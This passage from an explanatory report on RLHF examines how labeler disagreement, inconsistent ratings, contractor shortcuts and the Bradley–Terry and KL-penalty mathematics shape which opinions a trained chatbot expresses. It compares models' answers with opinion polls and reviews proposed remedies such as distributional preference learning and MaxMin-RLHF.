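People's preferences differ enough to affect who passes a test based on a developer's gold answers. In a survey for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of five countries chose among four answers to everyday prompts. One was a Llama model's default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians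 35%. If a developer had used the default as its gold answer, the average participant in every country would have failed a 75% test, with the average Indian participant failing by far the widest margin. Participants had no rules to follow and may have liked an answer for reasons unrelated to its values, but neither would make their choices mistakes.

### Agreement that comes from narrow rules

When labelers disagree, a team can discuss the difficult cases and add rules until they agree. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested what happens when separate teams do this. Six pairs of researchers, all co-authors of the study, started from the same short definitions and wrote guidelines for rating how appropriate, informative and humanlike chatbot replies were.

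Two of the pairs followed the full procedure. The members of each pair rated 50 replies independently, discussed their disagreements for up to 30 minutes, and rated the same replies again in a different order. They repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, then moved to a new batch. Agreement fell at first because the new replies included cases that their rules did not cover, but both pairs reached the target again. The other four pairs discussed their ratings but never repeated a batch, and none of them reached 0.7.

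The two successful pairs had become reliable using different standards. One judged a reply informative if it was specific, while the other considered how many sentences it had and whether its facts were correct. In the first two batches, members of the same pair agreed with each other more than with the other pair on all three qualities. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, in which each country builds up its own rules from precedent. OpenAI's shared chat room and Mercor's clarification tracker, which record or settle unusual cases one at a time, could have the same effect on a company's labelers.

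The researchers next recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and admitted only those who reached an average kappa above 0.7 with the pair whose guidelines they would use. These workers then rated a larger set of replies. The table gives the kappa between workers who used the same guidelines and between workers who used different ones.

| Guidelines | Appropriate | Informative | Humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
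| Both workers used the first pair's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both workers used the second pair's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One worker used each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

For humanlike replies, using different guidelines clearly reduced agreement. The result was less clear for informative replies, where workers who used the first pair's guidelines agreed slightly less with each other than with workers who used the second pair's. All the workers had passed a demanding test, but most still agreed only weakly afterwards. Passing a test on a small sample is therefore a weaker predictor of later work than a developer might hope. Even when two people reach a high kappa after arguing over the same 50 replies, strangers who follow their written rules may agree less.

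A team could avoid some of this by leaving contested items out of its tests, but Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, suggest that identifying them in advance would be difficult. They took 720 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data, recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course, and gave them deliberately general instructions. Two annotators compared each pair of answers and, at another time, scored each answer separately from 1 to 5.

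Agreement between annotators on the preferred answer, measured by kappa, was 0.40. It rose to 0.64 when the researchers dropped the 13% of pairs with the strongest disagreement, but dropping disputed items is bound to raise agreement. The items that caused strong disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that caused it in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dropping them would make more sense if they were the same in both formats. When the format changed, annotators gave the same verdict as before only 60% of the time, although most of the changes were to or from a tie.

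Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends mostly on the format and the choice of annotators. With only two people judging each item, some of the lack of overlap in disputed items must be due to chance. A developer who discards every item on which two labelers disagree is therefore choosing what to remove partly by accident, and may leave many contested questions in the data.

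### Whether a rating records a preference

Unlike Ben, who had firm opinions that the test counted as errors, other labelers may have no opinion until they are asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded preferences are not real ones in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which also recommended the "cannot judge" option. They draw on research into opinion surveys, including Converse's 1964 finding that people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may answer a question they have no view on to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

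Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and distinguished four kinds of response. One participant saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little basis for a preference. Another participant rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. This is a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating depends on which impression the person has at that moment. The third kind, a measurement artifact, comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it. The fourth, a genuine preference, should stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

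The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. They had selected only cases that were already inconsistent, so these proportions cannot be applied to ratings in general. Across all the near-identical items that the same person had rated in PRISM, about 20% of pairs differed by 15 points or more.

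Constructed preferences matter more here than random ratings, since they tend to arise on questions that involve values. Random ratings of a greeting, for example, will not teach a chatbot anyone's politics. If labelers form a view only when they see the task, its wording, the order of the answers and the examples in the guidelines can all affect that view. The developer controls all of these, so weak preferences among labelers would give its choices more influence, even if it hired a perfectly representative group.

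Wording affected the ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who kept only consistent raters could end up with a more cautious chatbot without intending to. Ghafouri and colleagues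 acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, the simplest alternative explanation, does not account for the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items reliably. They also found that demographic background, ideology and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company could not use these characteristics to screen for inconsistency.

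Averaging many ratings cancels out random errors, but it doesn't remove a shared bias, and the less consistent raters in PluriHarms leaned in one direction. Consistency checks also don't detect when labelers are answering different questions. If one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every check.

### Careless work, AI-written work and sabotage

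Strict checks are still necessary. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in confident answers. Developers also have to deal with labelers who don't try to do the job.

Some contractors who train OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for having AI do the work. One told Cox that people do it "all the time" and that, among thousands of workers, "there are tons that have been caught". Mercor said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. A contractor who admitted using AI said they had "felt no joy in the work". InstructGPT's labelers, by contrast, mostly told OpenAI that they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair. Working conditions may therefore affect how honestly people do the job.

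If a contractor secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better, the new model learns from an older model's preferences while the company believes it has collected a human judgement. Checking how often contractors agree with each other may not expose this and could even reward it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score better than individual workers did, at 0.58 against 0.32. When the researchers examined cases where the model and people disagreed, the researchers tended to side with the model. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than their human annotators did. A contractor who used a good model could therefore look more reliable than an honest colleague, and several who did so would make the whole team look more reliable.

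The people who review OpenAI contractors' work look for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, too many em dashes and tasks finished very quickly. One of the documents Cox obtained tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. They must not tell contractors why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reason would make it hard for a contractor who uses many em dashes without AI to defend themselves. Cox's report does not establish how often reviewers accuse the wrong person.

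A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox of either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. The contractor is probably right if several people judge every item. One bad rater could matter more in a project like InstructGPT, where most comparisons had only one rater, or Anthropic's in 2022, where the 20 most prolific workers each supplied about 4% of the data on average.

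Developers can catch this kind of behaviour without testing anyone's opinions. Suppose the team that rejected Ben had used only its 12 clear items and required nine correct answers. Ana and Ben would each pass about 97% of the time. Someone who chose at random would pass about 7% of the time, and someone who deliberately chose the worse answer would almost never pass.

For contested questions, the team could show labelers a few items twice, some weeks apart, and compare their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest small sets of repeated items as an affordable check. Ben would probably give the same unpopular answer both times, while someone choosing at random would often contradict themselves. A contractor who passed every task to a chatbot might do well on both tests, which helps explain why OpenAI's reviewers are looking for em dashes as a sign of chatbot-written text.

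## One score from many judgements

Labelers who pass every check still disagree, and the reward model turns their judgements into one score for each answer. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a balanced answer about eating meat and 40% prefer one that gives a verdict. The finished chatbot might give the balanced answer 60% of the time or almost always, depending partly on a setting the developer chooses.

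### From a split vote to a score

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. If the scores are equal, it predicts that people choose A half the time. A lead of 1 for A raises that to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift InstructGPT's scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

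For each comparison, the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss:

loss = −log P(the preferred answer wins)

If 60% of labelers prefer A, the average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that A wins. The loss is lowest when p is 0.6. The gap between the scores is then the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. The minority's preference still affects the scores at this stage, since a close vote produces a small gap.

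The gap between two answers' scores doesn't show whether individual labelers were unsure or disagreed with each other. A hundred unsure labelers who each choose A 60% of the time produce the same data as 60 who always choose A and 40 who always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as noisy readings of one shared scale of quality.

This calculation also assumes that many people judged the same pair. InstructGPT usually had one judgement per pair, and for a pair judged only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A reward model that memorised its data would treat every choice as certain. It learns something closer to 60% only if it has to fit one rule to many similar pairs. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled all their comparisons together and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed it by processing all the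 comparisons for a prompt at once. A developer who collects several judgements but keeps only the majority verdict would bring the problem back.

### How 60% becomes 98%

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot tries to earn a high average score without moving too far from its starting behaviour. In its simplest form, training maximises:

average score − β × average of log(p_new / p_old)

p_old is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer, and p_new is the probability after training. The second average, taken over the trained model's answers, measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. The KL penalty is this average multiplied by β (beta), a number the developer sets.

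At the best possible result, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. This requires the score minus β × log(p_new / p_old) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the solution, in which each new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the score:

p_new ∝ p_old × e^(score / β)

With two answers, training therefore multiplies the old odds by e^(gap / β). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and the gap is 0.405. If β is 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives A 98.3% of the time.

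A small β has this effect because it keeps the penalty for uniformity small. Moving from 60% to 98.3% adds about 0.155 to the average score. When β is 0.1, the move increases the penalty by only 0.059, which is less than the gain. When β is 1, the penalty increases by 0.59, so the model does better by staying at 60%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one set of experiments. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The table applies the formula to these values, starting from even odds. The columns show how often the chatbot would give A if 51%, 60% or 70% of labelers preferred it.

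| β | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 70% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 52.0% | 54.2% |

Values of β from different projects aren't directly comparable because they depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling both β and every score produces the same chatbot. Xiao and colleagues add that real reward models often get the scale wrong, for example by overfitting, and that β may then partly correct the error. If the reward model had made every gap between scores ten times too small, a β of 0.1 would be harmless.

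With a small team of labelers, this amplification makes the chatbot's answers sensitive to who is on the team. Suppose 24 of 40 labelers prefer A, everyone rates equally often, and β is 0.1. If the company replaced five of the 24 with people who prefer B, the share of labelers who prefer A would fall from 60% to 47.5%, and the chatbot would give A 27% of the time instead of 98%. Even if the company had picked the 40 labelers at random from the public, the share who prefer A could easily differ from the public's by 12.5 percentage points.

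The outcome is more extreme without a KL penalty, because a chatbot that only maximises its score gives the top-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of labelers prefer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse and attributes it to the missing penalty. But Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term, use it for the near-disappearance of minority preferences in ordinary RLHF, which includes the penalty.

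### Where the starting model comes in

The calculation so far assumed that the starting model gave both answers equally often. It usually won't, and any initial imbalance affects the result. Supervised fine-tuning tends to copy the proportions in the demonstrations, so if 60% of labelers write answers like A, the starting odds are already 1.5 to 1. If 60% then prefer A when rating, the majority counts a second time. Even a β of 1 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, and the chatbot gives A 69% of the time.

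Xiao and colleagues regard this as a bias in the algorithm, since it would remain even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. The bias can also work against the majority, because a large β keeps the model close to its starting habits. If the starting model gives A once in a thousand times and 70% of labelers prefer it, a β of 1 raises A only to about 0.2%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises A to 83%, but where the starting model gives both answers equally often, the same setting exaggerates the labelers' majority and nearly eliminates the minority's answer.

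In practice, training may stop before it reaches the optimum, leaving the chatbot somewhere between its starting behaviour and the values in the table. Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appears to have stopped training early for this kind of reason. They object that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it, because the model still moves towards a biased target.

Generating answers at a low temperature has the opposite effect. At a temperature of zero, software always picks the most probable token. If a single token decides between A and B, a chatbot that gives A a 51% probability will answer A every time. Developers have some reason to use low temperatures. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 judge summaries by a model trained with RLHF, the model did best at a temperature of zero.

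### The same result without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the solution above and turned it around, so that it gives an answer's score in terms of how much training changed its probability:

score = β × log(p_new / p_old) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. The resulting formula for the labelers' choices contains only the chatbot's probabilities before and after training. DPO fits this formula directly to the comparisons. If 60% of labelers prefer A, the loss is lowest when β times the change in the log odds equals 0.405. With even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the log odds have to change by 4.05, so the chatbot again gives A 98.3% of the time.

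DPO is therefore subject to the same amplification. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO still applies the KL penalty implicitly, by comparing the model being trained with the starting model. DPO and standard RLHF share an optimum only in theory, which assumes that the model is flexible enough and that training finishes. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO earned more reward than standard RLHF at the same distance from the starting model.

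Rafailov and colleagues also give a reason a chatbot should not reproduce every split in opinion. If half of all people believe a common misconception, a model should know about it but not assert it in half of its answers. When labelers judge a fact, the majority is often right, so amplifying the majority makes the chatbot more accurate. On a moral question, a 40% minority may have made no mistake. The training data does not mark questions as factual or moral, so the formula treats them alike.

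### When most people prefer the losing answer

With three or more answers, the highest score can go to an answer that most people like less than another. Take three answers to whether it is wrong to eat meat:

- Answer A says it is fine.
- Answer B gives both sides.
- Answer C says it is wrong.

Suppose 55% of labelers rank them A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Every pair is compared equally often.

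| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (both sides) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (wrong) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets a higher score than A, even though 55% of labelers rank A first. When training has minimised the loss, each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its comparisons, match its actual wins. The answer that wins more often overall therefore gets the higher score, and B wins more often than A. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 63% of the time, although it actually does so 45% of the time. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives B 99.5% of the time and A about 0.5% of the time.

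Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in general, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their average rate of winning if comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. In voting theory this rule is called the Borda count, and a candidate earns points according to its place on each ballot. A company that trains a reward model on many people's comparisons is in effect using this rule to combine their preferences, even if nobody there chose it.

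The Borda count favours answers that few people rank low, such as B in the example, which nobody puts last. This may be a good way to choose an answer for a divided public, and it would produce balanced answers even if labelers were never told to reward balance. A balanced chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its developer told labelers to reward balance, or that most people like balanced answers best.

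The result also depends on which answers the labelers see and how often they compare each pair. If they never see C, A beats B by 55% to 45%, so including C changes the winner even though it is nobody's first choice. A would also get the higher score if labelers compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared either of them with C.

In InstructGPT's rankings, each answer was compared with every other answer once, so the comparisons within a ranking were evenly spread. But labelers could rank only the answers they were given, which OpenAI's models had written, mostly models already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The rankings therefore could not favor an opinion that those models never expressed, even if it was popular.

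Borda counts also give voters a reason to lie. Suppose the 55% who like A best pretend that B is the worst answer and rank the three A, C, B. A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but C now wins 50% and B only 45%, so A gets the top score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers have this incentive. Changing the result this way would take many people in a large project, but it might take only a few in a team where 20 people produce most of the data.

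### What the labels leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's ratings but isn't given to the reward model. The obvious example is the labeler's identity, since developers pool everyone's comparisons. Other examples include a labeler's mood, the day of the week, and different readings of the same instruction.

They illustrate it with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. A few users can afford college only if they learn about the grant. The comparisons record only that most people preferred an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

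Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. An answer that mentions it helps by 1.2 units on average but loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Reward models rank answers by average benefit in some cases, such as when people's disagreements vary in the same way for every answer.

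It isn't obvious that a developer should give more weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues suggest a narrower exception, in which developers may want to give more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Developers would then need to know which labelers belong to the group, but most comparison data doesn't include this information.

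### Evidence from trained models

The arithmetic shows what training aims for, but there is much less evidence about how far real chatbots collapse. Xiao and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using comparisons Anthropic's crowdworkers made for its early chatbot. For each prompt, the researchers generated two answers and calculated how likely the starting model was to give one instead of the other. The probabilities were very often close to 0% or 100%. The reward model's preferences between the same answers were spread much more evenly, so the starting model's habits would often have outweighed those preferences.

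Xiao and colleagues interpret this as preference collapse happening in practice. But they measured the probability of exact wordings, which is weak evidence of opinions because two answers with very different probabilities might express the same view. They also acknowledge that differences in length may explain the pattern. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a long answer is almost always less probable than a short one.

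OpenAI's paper contains a hint of the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues tested how evenly their models divided probability between pairs of sentences, such as one that fits a stereotype and one that does not. InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 by this measure, but when told to be respectful, it divided probability less evenly and seemed more certain of its outputs, whether or not they matched the stereotype. The researchers found no clear pattern, and the test did not involve contested opinions.

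### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues worked out that, for the chatbot to match the reward model's preferences, a bonus for variety would have to replace the KL penalty. This bonus rewards the chatbot for giving answers to which it assigns a low probability. The starting model then no longer affects the result, and each answer's probability is proportional to e^score. If two answers' scores differ by 0.405, the higher-scoring one gets 60% of their combined probability, whatever the starting odds.

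Dropping the starting model caused a different problem, because that model keeps the text readable. In one example, the chatbot repeated "thank" hundreds of times. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. They measured the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B with β at 1, the mismatch fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57.

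The improvement had drawbacks. In that comparison, the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, and the measure of variety fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the bonus was meant to increase variety. The researchers suggest the model may have concentrated on the answers that qualified for the bonus. Even a perfect match would only reproduce the reward model's preferences, including any that came from having only 40 labelers or from the Borda count.

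### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to show where people disagree. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. One version predicts an average and a spread. A 60% win rate could mean that an answer is slightly better than its rival or that people disagree strongly about it. Comparisons with other answers help distinguish the two. If the answer also wins only 60% of the time against a terrible one, people probably disagree about it.

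The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in some tasks and judged harm in others. They mixed the two sets without marking which was which, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. The figure was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harm data, but 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture revealed that its labels followed two different standards.

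A developer can use the spread to be cautious, and judge each answer by the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The most successful cautious version did so for 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers (66% against 68%). The researchers tested the reward models without training a chatbot on them.

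The low end of the range is a more questionable guide for opinions. An answer that most people love and some hate would lose to one that nobody minds, so relying on the low end gives a partial veto to whoever objects most. It would probably push a chatbot further towards balanced answers about meat. The range also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. It could be wide because vegetarians and farmers rated the answer differently, or because some labelers were careless.

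### Protecting the worst-off group

Another proposal, as its name suggests, is MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to maximise the reward of whichever group gets the least. Xiao and colleagues cite the MaxMin-RLHF paper for the argument that no single reward function can represent people with diverse preferences. For the imaginary college chatbot, maximising the lowest group's reward could protect the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

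The rule's weakness is that it ignores group size. Suppose two groups want opposite answers and feel equally strongly. The worse-off group does best when the chatbot gives each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60% to 40% or 95% to 5%. Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. Vegetarians are an easy case, but a developer could divide the same labelers by country, religion or age and protect a different minority each time.

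### Letting people accept several answers

All these repairs work on ratings that developers have already collected. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that comparisons hide agreement from the start, because they force people to choose between answers. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written answers to questions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three answers to each question and could mark any number of them as acceptable.

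At least two answers were acceptable to a majority for 85 of the 107 questions (79%). Picking only the most accepted answer gave a misleading picture of what people would tolerate. The answers in the third position were the most accepted for only 14 questions, but a majority accepted them for 73.

The 79% figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more answers did not agree noticeably less with the others, but 20 people are too few to show much. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, some accepted both a pragmatic answer about using Malay in a private company and one about the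 language's place in national identity.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they describe their study as a diagnosis. Their criticism applies most directly to a system that keeps only one winner for each question. An ordinary reward model scores every answer, and if two answers get equal scores, RLHF does not change their relative odds. When β is small, even small gaps in the scores make people's answers disappear. Asking people which answers are acceptable would not prevent that unless the developer also changed the training.

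A chatbot can sometimes combine several acceptable answers instead of choosing one. Chua and colleagues use the example of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. An answer that explained both dates might satisfy nearly everyone, but labelers can choose it only if a model or a person writes it and they are shown it.

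## Whose opinions trained models express

The way developers combine ratings can exaggerate a majority among labelers, but that doesn't tell us which opinions a finished chatbot gives. If a small team's views dominated a chatbot's answers, those answers should resemble the answers of people like the team and change when the team changes. Many researchers have looked for a resemblance between models and particular groups of people, but very few have changed the team to see whether the model's answers change.

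### Comparing a model with an opinion poll

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, with those of the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from abortion to automation. Pew had recorded its respondents' age, income, religion and politics, so the researchers could compare each model with the public as a whole and with 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

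The researchers gave a model each question with its lettered answers and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, rather than asking the model to write a reply. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. If "A" had a rescaled probability of 70%, they treated the model like a population in which 70% of people choose A.

To compare the model's percentages with the public's, they used the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of movement that turns one set of percentages into the other, where moving every answer by one step costs 1. Moving somebody from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" therefore costs less than moving them to "not at all". The researchers converted the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1 and averaged it over the questions:

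similarity = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

Suppose a poll asks how often it is acceptable to eat meat, and 40% of people say always, 30% usually, 20% rarely and 10% never.

| Model's probabilities | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% "always" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 100% "usually" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 25% on each answer | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Same as the public | 0 | 1 |

In this example, a model that guesses at random resembles the public more than one that always gives the most popular answer. The measure rewards a spread of answers, so a model can score high without favoring any of them.

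None of the nine models closely matched the public's opinions, and each of the 60 groups came closer than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models gave answers closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated, well-off people. The table compares GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning.

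| Political group | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, resembled every group less than GPT-3 did, including liberals, but it moved further from conservatives than from liberals. Much of the overall drop probably occurred because the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, such as approving of Joe Biden, and no group of people is that united. Santurkar and colleagues found that it gave the most common view among liberals and moderates without reflecting the disagreement within those groups, as one would expect if reinforcement learning turns small majorities into near-certainties. GPT-3's higher scores may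 be partly due to how it spread its probability over the answers.

Training on human feedback did not always have this effect. AI21's feedback-trained model resembled much the same groups as the base models, so the shift depended on something specific to OpenAI's training. OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models, and we cannot tell from the comparison whether the labelers, the instructions or the text caused the shift.

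Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as a member of a given group. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models remained better at imitating some groups than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reports that reward models also matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting was not enough to correct these problems.

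### Whether a poll shows what a chatbot would say

A multiple-choice poll makes the model choose one of the listed answers, whereas a user who asks a chatbot about meat gets a few paragraphs, often with arguments on both sides. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not carry over to open conversation. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use and miss the bias that can appear in realistic exchanges.

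The researchers made the problem worse by counting only the probabilities of the listed letters and rescaling them to total 100%. If a model gave the four letters 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and the other 90% went to the start of a careful paragraph, the method would record 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Even when a question offered a refusal as one of its letters, feedback-trained models chose it as little as 1% or 2% of the time, although their developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues. The format evidently suppressed some of the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

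A small change in wording might also change the answer. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the answers in a different order, and got similar results. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested many more variations in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They took 239 statements from websites that help European voters find a suitable party. One statement, for example, supports free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement six ways, including negated and reversed versions, and combined each version with 12 sets of instructions. They then sampled 30 answers to each of the 72 resulting prompts per statement.

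Under this procedure, the answers of a model that merely tended to say "agree" would cancel out. The answers from OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, still leaned consistently to the left. They favoured welfare spending, environmental protection and liberal social policies, and opposed restrictions on migration, but showed hardly any leaning on law and order. This result addresses the worry about wording well, but it does less to address the complaint about forced choice, since the model still had to agree or disagree.

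For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta-led survey of people in five countries, researchers had 21 models reply freely to the everyday prompts that participants saw, rather than choose between set answers. A judge built on GPT-4o classified the replies on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For example, a chatbot might answer "I'm struggling with a loss" by offering the comfort of faith or by saying that healing takes time.

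In English, the scores of all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. The 15,000 people's scores were spread in every direction around the middle, and only 41% of people scored at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

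Some of the spread among people must be noise. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these two scales, and the main analysis left out every case where the participant chose the Llama model's default answer. Americans usually chose the default, so a typical American's position rests on five or six choices, while a model's position is an average over all the prompts. Having so few choices per person makes the difference in variety between people and models look larger than it is, but it can't explain why every model ended up on the same side.

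The lack of variety also limits what models can learn from labelers' ratings. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, the usual way to prepare a rating task, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. The researchers also tried several training methods on PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings with answers from 21 models. None could reliably steer a model towards any of the four kinds of values. They then asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". Traditional values now appeared in 60% of the sets, so the models could evidently write such answers but seldom did by default. Every training method also worked better.

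Readers notice a slant in ordinary answers too. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Readers differ on where the centre lies, but Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to see a slant towards their own side. Many of the models could give a more neutral answer when prompted to, and more users trusted it.

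### The developers' own tests

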